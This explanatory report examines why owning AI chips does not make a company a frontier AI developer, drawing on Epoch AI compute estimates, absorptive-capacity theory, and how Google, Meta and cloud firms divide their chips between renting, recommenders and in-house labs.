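# Why owning compute does not make an actor a frontier developer

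## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

AI chips are processors designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks at high speed. Companies install them in data centres, often by the hundred thousand, to train and run large AI models. Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies that do not train the leading models. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), own almost none of the chips they use. A stock of chips is therefore an unreliable measure of who can build advanced AI, although investors and governments often use it as one because chips are costly and fairly easy to count.

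### What the chips do, and how to count them

A developer needs chips for three kinds of work. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well; Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model in 2024 on 16,000 chips. Inference is the running of a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Research computation covers the experiments developers run along the way, including small trial models, tests of new methods and runs that fail. The final training run gets most of the public attention but need not take most of the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates computing capacity from public evidence, reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and the combination of research and training. The institute's earlier work on 2024 found that experiments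 took more of OpenAI's research and training compute than final training runs did.

"Compute" can mean either an amount of computation or the capacity to perform it. Researchers count the amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Capacity is the speed at which a stock of chips can perform these operations. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, a compact format that leading developers now widely use. At that speed, one H100 would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day, and a million of them would perform about 1.7 × 10^26. Real workloads run well below the peak speed.

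The usual unit for comparing different makes of chip is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100.

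The unit is rough because chips also differ in memory, in how fast data moves in and out of them, and in how reliable their software is. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and less accurate for other work. For example, *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

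A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models that are among the best in existence or at most a few months behind them. Some laws define the term differently. The definition used here depends on the quality of the models, so an organisation with comparatively few chips can meet it, and the leading Chinese laboratories may do so.

### Owning, renting and deciding

Saying that a company "has compute" can mean that it owns chips, rents them, or decides what runs on them. A company often does only some of these.

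A financing deal of June 2026 separated the ownership of AI chips from their use. Broadcom (2026), which develops custom AI chips, announced $35 billion from investors led by the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity at sites of the data-centre company Fluidstack. Quartz (2026) reported that a unit of Apollo set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for this one transaction, to acquire the chips. The vehicle owns the chips and leases them out, Fluidstack houses them, and Anthropic uses them for its models. Identifying the owner of this capacity therefore would not show who could build a frontier model with it.

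The company that rents chips does not always decide how they are used. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. It also runs OpenAI's models for business clients on its own chips, which OpenAI cannot redirect to its research. A developer inside a large company may not rent chips at all. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses whatever share of the chips its parent company allots to it.

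Cloud contracts in this market commonly last about five years, but renters still face a risk that owners do not. In the prospectus it published in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

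### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls the largest data centre operators hyperscalers, though some lists leave Oracle out. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

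These figures are estimates, because chip makers do not publish what each customer bought. Epoch AI calculates how many chips each maker sold from its reported revenue and average chip prices, then allots the chips to buyers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are simple to allot because each company kept its own chips through 2025. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to allot because the company has many customers and discloses only that the four or five largest bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide up that half, Epoch AI averages outside analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000.

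The institute then compares the shares with each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to about 13%, because at 11% the portion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have shrunk in a year when Meta was building rapidly for AI.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for them many times, and reports the median result and the range that holds the middle 90% of results. For Google's whole fleet, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a median of 4.98 million H100e and a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million.

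Some errors may lie outside such ranges. The analysts' estimates date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the 2025 split is partly extrapolation. Evidence on Oracle is thin for the years before 2025. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, and may credit a technology company with all the chips in a data centre that the company shares with outside investors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about a million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by around 5%. An error of that size moves the 71% figure by a few points, but only a much larger one would overturn the finding that a handful of companies own most of the chips.

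### Who uses them

In September 2026 Epoch AI published companion estimates of the compute that five large American developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI division, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has acquired.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
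|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

The table's estimates rest on evidence of varying quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and market rental prices gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the table's 1.74 million. The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had about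 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplied that by 865 H100e per megawatt, a lower rate than for Nvidia chips alone, because Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide mainly because it is unclear how the parent companies divide their chips between the laboratory and the rest of the business.

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide, and the five developers used 38% of that.

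With an installation delay of two quarters, the operational stock drops to about 12 million and the five developers' share comes to 51%. That overstates the effect, because slower installation would also reduce the chips available to DeepMind and Meta. Using the slow end of the institute's installation range in its formulas for those two laboratories lowers the five-developer total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Errors in the estimates for individual developers matter more. If all five were at the bottom of their ranges, they would have used 27% of a 16-million stock, and if all five were at the top, 55%, though neither case is likely. The institute's conclusion that the five probably used less than half seems right.

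The 38% covers only part of frontier work. It leaves out the Chinese laboratories and the internal AI efforts of Microsoft and Amazon, about whose size little is public. It probably also leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, which could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own total. Subtracting 38% from 71% does not give the share that the hyperscalers keep for themselves, because the ownership share counts all chips sold, the use share counts only those in operation, and the hyperscalers own much of what the developers use. Epoch AI offers only likely candidates for who or what used the compute that the five did not: smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely downloadable models, and AI for other purposes such as image generation, biology, robotics and the ranking of posts and advertisements.

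OpenAI and Anthropic use 2.93 million of the 6.13 million H100e, nearly half, but cloud companies own virtually all of that compute. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the whole first half of the year, and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic has since started a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. But partners still secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

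These figures are for December 2025. The institute's list of chip research includes sales data updated on 24 November 2026, but no later breakdown of ownership or use. The proportions have certainly changed since then. SpaceX began renting a large part of its chips to Anthropic in May 2026 and agreed to rent others to Google from October. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute roughly fourfold a year, while the world total has grown roughly threefold a year, so the five developers' combined share is probably now higher than 38%.

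### Three claims about ownership

The figures bear on three claims that are easy to run together.

Owning AI chips is not sufficient for frontier development. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are among the five largest owners, but none is among the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most compute available. Epoch AI judges the laboratories inside Google and Meta to be much more advanced than those inside Microsoft and Amazon, and Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers. Ownership figures cannot show why some large owners are not leading developers. A company that never wanted to train a leading model is not evidence that training one is hard, so evidence of difficulty has to come from what owners attempted and how those attempts went.

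An actor also does not need to own compute to be a frontier developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic are examples of developers that rent it. They depend on someone being willing to rent to them, and the warning in Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company does not take this for granted.

Owning chips is also weak evidence that a company can develop frontier models. This is a separate claim, because something can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a result and still be good evidence of it, as smoke is of fire. Ranking companies by the chips they own would place Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle far above OpenAI and Anthropic, which gets the order of the developers badly wrong. The ranking still has some value, since Google comes first and does run a frontier laboratory, and a company with a million chips is more likely to be a developer than one with neither chips nor the money to rent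 them. But it is weak compared with evidence about who decides what the chips run and what that organisation has built before.

These claims concern only who owns the chips, and compute itself remains important. A developer that rents a million H100e has full use of them, and access on that scale may well be the largest single factor in what it can build. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100e would let a laboratory carry out dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The smallest user in the table had more than 600,000 H100e. Anthropic, which owns little compute, told investors that its ability to develop frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and it has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure in the years ahead.

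## Absorptive capacity: why having an input is not the same as being able to use it

A company that can run a million chips still has to know what to run on them. In 1989 and 1990, the management researchers Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal set out a theory of how organisations acquire this kind of know-how, with American manufacturing in mind. They defined absorptive capacity as an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argued that this ability comes mostly from what the organisation already knows. Within about twenty years, more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books had cited the idea, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*. The theory is about knowledge, whereas chips are machinery, so using it to make predictions about chip owners takes some care.

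### The 1989 model

Economists had usually treated research as producing only new information, which leaks to rivals and so discourages firms from paying for research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a firm also learns to understand others' findings by doing its own research. A firm that does no research of its own can make little use of its rivals' results, even when they are public.

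Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, a paper that extends the model, gives its core as one equation:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

Here z is what a firm adds to its knowledge in one period, and M is its own investment in research. ΣMⱼ is the total research investment of all the other firms in the industry, and θ is the fraction of that research that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from university and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the knowledge available from outside the firm that the firm can understand and use.

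The value of γ rises as the firm does more research (M), though at a diminishing rate, and is lower where the subject is harder to learn. Doing research therefore gives the firm its own findings and also helps it understand everyone else's.

Invented numbers can illustrate the second effect. Dreyfus gives the share of outside research a firm absorbs as γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where M is the firm's own research and d is the difficulty of the subject. Suppose the rest of the industry does 1,000 units of research, of which 30% leaks out, and universities add 100, making a pool of 400 units. At a difficulty of 100, a firm that does 10 units of research absorbs about a tenth of the pool and gains 48 units in total, including its own. A firm that does 100 units absorbs 63% of the pool and gains 353, including 253 from outside research. If the difficulty were 400, the second firm would gain only 188.

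That last case matters for rich latecomers. In the model, absorptive capacity lowers the cost of acquiring knowledge, but a firm without it can still pay the full cost if it has the money. The model also separates two problems that look the same from outside: a newcomer may learn little because the leaders keep their methods secret (a low θ) or because it cannot follow what they publish (a low γ). More experience helps only with the second problem.

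Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, found two faults in the model's form. It makes a firm's absorptive capacity independent of how much research its rivals do. It also assumes that a firm's own research always becomes more useful for absorption as the subject gets harder, which cannot be true at the extreme where nobody can absorb anything. Their more general version keeps the central idea that a firm's own research helps it learn from others, but only at intermediate levels of difficulty. Where learning is effortless or impossible, the firm's own research does nothing for absorption.

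### Prior knowledge, gatekeepers and lockout

The equation does not describe what happens inside a firm. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) begins with the psychology of learning. People remember new things by connecting them to things they already know. In one experiment it cites, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Prior knowledge helps only if it is related to the new material and comes from more than brief exposure.

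A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because knowledge that enters at one point has to reach the people who can use it. Often a few gatekeepers follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. Even a brilliant gatekeeper achieves little if those colleagues lack the background to understand the translation. Cohen and Levinthal also thought that relying on a few gatekeepers works badly when a technology is changing fast, because nobody can tell in advance which part of the firm will need a given piece of news. In that situation, they recommended exposing many employees to outside developments.

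Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, engaging consultants or taking over another company. Much of what makes technical staff effective is knowledge specific to the firm, such as its routines, its needs and who knows what. A good part of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. Cohen and Levinthal cite findings of long delays before new technical staff became fully integrated, especially in product and process development. Meta's rebuilding of its AI group is a recent test of how far money can shorten such delays.

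Absorptive capacity is also path-dependent, meaning that what a firm can learn now depends on what it learned before. Earlier knowledge makes further learning easier and helps the firm judge early signs that a new technology will matter. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal called lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to read such signs, so it sees no reason to start again. If it later notices what it has missed, catching up requires more investment than before, and staying out may be the sensible choice.

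Cohen and Levinthal argued that returning to a field may not be in a locked-out firm's interest, which is a weaker claim than that the firm could not return. A company or government that cares little about the expense can therefore escape a lockout that would keep an ordinary business out.

### What the survey evidence showed

Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory by looking at research budgets. If research only produced inventions, the difficulty of learning from outsiders should have little effect on how much firms spend on it. If research also builds absorptive capacity, firms should spend more where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb.

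They combined US Federal Trade Commission data on the sales and research spending of individual business units from 1975 to 1977 with a survey by Richard Levin and colleagues. The survey asked managers of industrial research laboratories to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to technical progress in their line of business. The full sample covered 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business.

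Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of how hard learning was, so they used the type of science as a proxy. They reasoned that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied sciences such as metallurgy, because they are aimed less closely at its problems. The results were consistent with firms spending more on research when outside knowledge is harder to use. In one of their estimates, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with research spending higher by 0.189% of sales, and each extra point for an applied science with spending lower by 0.080% of sales. The difference was statistically significant under all three estimation methods. Firms in chemicals and electrical equipment also spent more on research where more knowledge leaked to rivals, contrary to what the traditional view would predict, although this result fell just short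 of significance under one method.

Computer science was an exception. Cohen and Levinthal had classed it as applied, but its coefficient resembled those of some basic sciences. They suggested that its rapid advance had made it hard to keep up with. They had already listed speed as something that makes learning difficult, but they had not used it to classify the sciences, and they offered it as an explanation only after seeing the result. If they were right, the theory should apply especially strongly to AI.

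All this evidence is indirect, since it concerns how firms set their research budgets and leaves open whether firms with more absorptive capacity learned more from others. Later studies come closer to answering that question. Leahy and Neary list support from a panel of industries in thirteen OECD countries, data on individual firms and a case study of pharmaceutical companies. They found a 1998 study by Katharine Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. Wakelin used one data set to classify exporting firms as innovators or non-innovators and another to measure research spillovers, and found that the innovators' exports responded more to spillovers.

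### Potential capacity, and assets that take time to build

A firm may understand outside knowledge and still do nothing with it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) therefore divides the concept into potential capacity, the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, and realised capacity, the ability to transform and exploit it. A company whose researchers can explain every paper from the leading AI laboratories has potential capacity. It has not realised that capacity if its managers give the chips to other divisions, or if its teams cannot turn the papers into a working training run. An outsider can count recruits and publications fairly easily, but these are mostly signs of potential capacity.

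Research on business strategy explains the same gap in terms of a firm's assets. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece argued that inventors often earn less from their inventions than imitators do because an invention makes money only in combination with complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales service. Whoever holds those assets, he argued, may collect most of the profit. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but lost the market to rivals better placed to make, sell and service such machines.

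The owner of AI chips holds the complementary asset, while the developer has the invention. By Teece's argument, an owner can do well by charging developers for access, without building a leading model itself. Oracle, for example, charges OpenAI for access. An owner that hasn't built a frontier model may therefore have made a business decision not to.

If an owner of compute wants to build a leading model, its progress depends on how fast it can acquire what it lacks. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares a firm's assets to the water in a bathtub. The firm can change the flow from the tap at once, but the level takes time to rise. A firm can buy some assets, but it has to accumulate others, such as a reputation or research know-how, and hurrying is wasteful, an effect the paper calls time compression diseconomies. A steady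 research budget over a given period adds more know-how than twice the budget over half the period, because some learning depends on the results of earlier learning. Chips can be bought, so even if they arrive late, the owner has them as soon as they are delivered.

Know-how goes out of date, and how quickly it does so determines how much a head start is worth. To keep the mathematics simple, Dreyfus makes the extreme assumption that in a changing field, a firm's absorptive capacity depends only on the research it does in the current period, so a newcomer that matches the leader's research this year can absorb as much as the leader. Cohen and Levinthal assume that capacity accumulates, which favours whoever started first. AI probably falls somewhere in between. Many training methods from a few years ago are obsolete, but experience in diagnosing problems with large training runs is likely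 to stay useful for longer. How quickly well-funded newcomers have caught up is better evidence on this point than the theory.

### From knowledge to chips

The 1989 equation has no term for machinery. A chip does the same arithmetic for any owner who can supply it with power, cooling and software. The theory applies only to the know-how that turns chips into a good model, such as how to keep thousands of them working together, prepare data, choose experiments, and judge from small trial runs whether a large one will succeed.

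Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation fully built into capital equipment to spread faster than one that demands expertise from its users. A company that buys an AI chip benefits from years of design work without learning any of it. By Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning, chips should spread widely while the ability to train leading models spreads slowly.

Chips enter the equation indirectly, because much AI research consists of experiments that run on them. Giving chips to researchers raises an owner's M, and with it γ, while renting them out or using them to rank advertisements raises neither by much. On this reading, using large amounts of compute for research over several years is one of the main ways to build absorptive capacity, and the theory is compatible with the view that compute is the largest single factor in what a developer can do.

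Applied to chip owners that try to build leading models, the theory yields expectations that evidence could contradict.

| Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| With equal compute, companies that have trained large models before build better ones. | Newcomers regularly match established developers in their first or second large run. |
| Related experience counts most. Running a cloud business teaches a company to operate chips, but teaches it little about training language models. | Cloud companies that try reach the frontier as fast as companies that began with language models. |
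| Newcomers learn to operate chips sooner than they learn to choose good experiments, because suppliers build much of the operating knowledge into their products. | Newcomers do good research early and struggle for longer with operations. |
| A company that stops training leading models finds it more expensive to return the longer it waits. | Companies return after long pauses at little extra cost. |
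| Doubling the budget cuts the time needed by less than half. | Crash programmes halve the time for twice the annual budget. |

If researchers left several leading laboratories, founded a company, bought a great many chips and reached the frontier in two years, their success would fit the claim that prior knowledge matters, since they brought it with them. But it would count against the further claim that the important knowledge is specific to a firm and takes years to build there. If individuals rather than firms carry most of the know-how, a chip owner can reach the frontier by hiring them, and the limit becomes the number of people with the right experience.

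The theory does not always favour the leaders. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, use absorptive capacity to ask whether poorer countries catch up with richer ones. In their equation, growth comes partly from invention and partly from imitation, and the further behind a country is, the more it grows from a given intensity of imitation. A country at half the leader's productivity gets nine times as much growth from the same intensity of imitation as a country at 90%. But a country that is further behind may need more skilled people to copy anything at all, and so may imitate less. Which effect is larger determines whether the country catches up or falls further behind.

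If AI laboratories are at all like countries in this respect, a well-funded compute owner with some competent staff should approach the frontier quickly and then slow down. It can copy published methods and freely downloadable models at first, but near the frontier there is less left to copy, and the leaders have reasons to keep it secret. Stalling a year behind the best models would therefore be weak evidence of poor absorptive capacity, since even a capable owner would progress slowly at that point.

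AI may also change how organisations absorb knowledge. For *Minds and machines* (2026), Pedota reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts at eight firms built around AI. Pedota argues that the theory of absorptive capacity has always assumed that people do the learning, and that AI now gives firms a second way to take in knowledge, by finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data without first linking them to familiar concepts. This could make what a firm can learn depend less on its past. But Pedota also finds that firms need knowledge of AI to benefit from it, including how to adjust and interpret the systems, prepare data, and fit the tools into the organisation. Firms build up this kind of know-how about complex information technology by using it.

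Eight firms are enough to suggest mechanisms but too few to show how large the effects are, and Pedota studies how firms in general use AI, which is a different problem from training a frontier model. Still, a chip owner can now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and these agents supply some of the know-how it once had to hire. The gap in know-how should narrow if the best agents are open to everyone, but the leading laboratories currently keep stronger models for their own use, which preserves some of their advantage.

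### The circularity objection

Suppose a company buys 300,000 chips and produces a mediocre model, and an analyst concludes from the model alone that the company lacked absorptive capacity. If the model had been excellent, the same analyst would have concluded that the company had plenty. Used this way, the theory fits any outcome, so it can't predict how well a company will use its chips.

This is easy to do because the concept is vague. Pedota notes that researchers have often criticised it as opaque and reified, meaning that people treat an abstraction as a definite thing inside the firm. In their own test, Cohen and Levinthal used a proxy for the difficulty of learning and inferred the importance of absorptive capacity from how much firms spent.

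The statistical evidence has a further weakness. Tests typically find that firms gain more from their rivals' research when they do more of their own, and *R&D/Returns Causality* calls this a puzzle. A firm that does half of all the research in its industry would seem to have little to learn from rivals that do 5% each, yet the tests find the effect anyway. The results may reflect innate differences between firms, with those that are better at research both spending more on it and gaining more from it. If so, a chip owner's research record would still help outsiders judge its abilities, but spending more on research would not make the owner better at using what its rivals discover.

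Defenders of the theory have replied mainly by breaking the concept into observable parts. *Validation of an instrument* (2010) offers a scale that measures acquiring, assimilating, transforming and exploiting knowledge separately, tested on data from 168 Spanish organisations. Pedota follows a 2018 scheme by Song and colleagues that separates a firm's effort to find knowledge, its existing stock of knowledge, and its means of passing knowledge on internally. Lim's thesis, *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries* (2000), examines several sources of capacity, including a firm's own research and its ties to outside scientists. An observer can record most of these before knowing how a project turns out.

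The replies show that a careful researcher can avoid circular reasoning, but they don't justify the looser use of the idea in commentary on AI companies, where writers usually judge a company's absorptive capacity after seeing its model. Anyone who applies the theory to a chip owner should choose the indicators before seeing the result. Reasonable indicators include how many of its staff have trained large models, how good its earlier models were for the compute they used, and how much of its compute goes to research. They must then check the same indicators for owners that succeeded, because a trait shared by both groups can't explain why only one succeeded.

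Several simpler explanations are also worth considering before concluding that a company lacks absorptive capacity. The company may never have tried to build a leading model, its rivals may have kept the crucial methods secret, or its researchers may have received only a small part of the chips.

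## What the large owners use their chips for

The simplest reason an owner of many chips may not develop a frontier model is that it uses the chips for something else. Epoch AI sorts the hyperscalers' uses into renting chips to customers, supplying an in-house AI laboratory, and running AI inside products such as search engines and social networks, but it does not know which use takes the most chips. Only the in-house laboratory can make the owner a frontier developer, and it competes for chips with businesses that already make money.

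### Renting chips and running other companies' models

Oracle mainly rents its AI chips to cloud customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies overall, and Epoch AI thinks they are almost certainly the three largest in AI too. There are also dozens of neoclouds, which are newer and smaller cloud companies that focus on AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation, a little under half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. CoreWeave probably owned more AI compute than xAI at that time, but its business is supplying developers such as OpenAI.

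Google's accounts show how profitable this trade has become. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that Google Cloud made $5.3 billion in operating income on $17.7 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, operating income had reached $11.12 billion on revenue of $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The operating margin rose from 30% to 36%. These totals include security, data analysis and office software, but Alphabet credits AI with much of the growth.

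Google now also sells some of its chips outright. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the Cloud division's growth that quarter. When a rental contract ends, Google could give the chips to DeepMind, but it doesn't have that option with chips it has sold.

Cloud companies also use their own chips to run models that other developers trained, as Microsoft does for OpenAI, which receives part of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that counting such chips would raise both Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute by roughly a quarter. Based on the December 2025 medians, the increase would be about 730,000 H100e for the two developers combined, more than SpaceXAI used for all purposes. The estimate is uncertain (the upper bound for OpenAI is a half), but it shows that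 a cloud company can use a great many chips to run frontier models it did not train.

### Ranking posts and choosing advertisements

Meta and Google earn most of their money from advertising, which depends on recommender systems. These systems predict how likely a person is to watch, click on or buy each of many items, then show that person the most promising ones. Many of them, including Meta's GEM, are now large transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. They therefore need the same kinds of chips as a frontier laboratory, and they need them all day because every visit to Facebook or Instagram requires new predictions.

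Recommender systems bring large returns quickly. Meta told investors that AI recommendations accounted for much of a 5% yearly rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI infers that Meta's enlargement of its recommenders over several years could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to the company. This is a guess based on viewing time, since neither Meta nor Google publishes what these systems earn or how much compute they use.

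When Google's chips run Gemini to match advertisements to searches, they are running a frontier laboratory's model but not helping to train the next one. Alphabet has used its Gemini models for two years to help its advertising system understand what people are searching for, with nearly one new model launch a month. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as much as Cloud.

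### How Google and Meta divide their chips

Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that she expected "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" to go to the Cloud business that year. She repeated the figure at an investor conference in March (transcript, Alphabet 2026). She had put the 2025 share at about half.

Ashkenazi's forecast is the firmest figure available on how any large owner divides its chips, because she oversees the spending. She did not say whether she was counting chips, computing speed or money. Google's Cloud business includes running Gemini for paying companies, so the figure does not mean that outsiders' projects get half of Google's chips.

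DeepMind's compute, counting everything used to run its models, is the compute Google doesn't give to Cloud, minus what recommenders and other internal systems use, plus what Cloud uses to run Gemini. If Cloud gets half of Google's compute, DeepMind's share exceeds half only if Gemini uses more compute in Cloud than the internal systems do. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini uses less. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind in December 2025 equals about 40% of the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents that Google probably had in operation, with a range of 25% to 64%.

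The evidence on Meta is weaker. Epoch AI cites third-party estimates that Meta divided its chips roughly equally between frontier AI and recommenders in mid-2025. Those estimates predate the company's turn towards frontier AI later that year, when Mark Zuckerberg promised his new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's estimate of the laboratory's compute in December 2025 equals 43% of the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned, with a range of 26% to 71%. The comparison is inexact because Meta had begun to rent chips from other companies and had probably not yet installed all of its own. The evidence is consistent with Meta using anywhere from about a third to two thirds of its chips for frontier AI.

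Google's AI laboratory, search business and Cloud division compete for its AI chips, called TPUs. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg in a story The Star published as *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). The laboratory's large training runs can also displace its researchers' own projects. Andrew Dai, a former DeepMind researcher, said that one such run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Dai later left to found a company because he did not expect to get enough compute at Google for a project on understanding images. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training. He left in 2024 to co-found Reflection AI, believing that reinforcement learning,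 in which a model learns by trial and reward, would be the next advance.

These accounts come from people who left Google, and several of them now run companies that benefit from the idea that researchers are better off elsewhere. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for giving compute to its most important priorities. But Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, has described the same scarcity. He told Fortune (2026) that "even someone like Google" lacked the compute for two frontier projects at once, which was one reason the company merged its two AI laboratories in 2023. Google, the largest owner of AI chips in the world, had to close down one of two competing frontier efforts to supply the other.

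### The choice between renting and training

An owner can compare training its own model with renting out its chips by estimating what an hour of chip time would earn from each. Let V be the return it expects from an hour of training, and R the rent for that hour. The chip needs power and cooling either way, so those costs roughly cancel out. If nobody has reserved the chip, training is more profitable when V is greater than R. If a customer has already reserved it, the owner also incurs B, the cost of breaking the contract divided by the number of hours freed. Training is then more profitable only when V − B is greater than R.

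Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, which supply 876 million chip-hours a year and could be rented out at $2 per chip-hour for $1.75 billion. Suppose also that a leading model would be worth $15 billion to the owner and a failed attempt would be worth nothing. Ignoring the cost of staff and data, the owner should train a model rather than rent out the chips if it thinks the chance of success is above about 12%. If the chips are already under contract and breaking it costs another $1 per chip-hour, the chance has to be above 17.5%.

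Higher rents raise the chance of success an owner needs to justify training its own model. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by around 30% that year. In the example, that increase would raise the required chance of success for unreserved chips from 12% to 15%. When strong demand for AI pushes up rents, an owner with doubtful prospects therefore has more reason to leave the training to others.

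Know-how affects whether an actor should train a model or rent out its chips, because it raises the chance that training succeeds. An experienced developer that estimates its chance at 30% should train, while a newcomer with identical chips and a 5% chance should rent them out. Owners rent chips to developers partly because developers expect to gain more from an hour of chip time, and so can pay more than the owners expect to earn by using the chips themselves.

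The formula leaves out some things that matter in practice. Training a leading model takes a large block of compute, so one spare hour, or even a few thousand spare chips, may be almost useless for it. An owner therefore has to compare whole programmes. Renting to a rival also helps the rival build a better model, a disadvantage to the owner that the rent does not reflect. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, has called its sales of compute to Anthropic a natural consequence of Google's being a "platform company".

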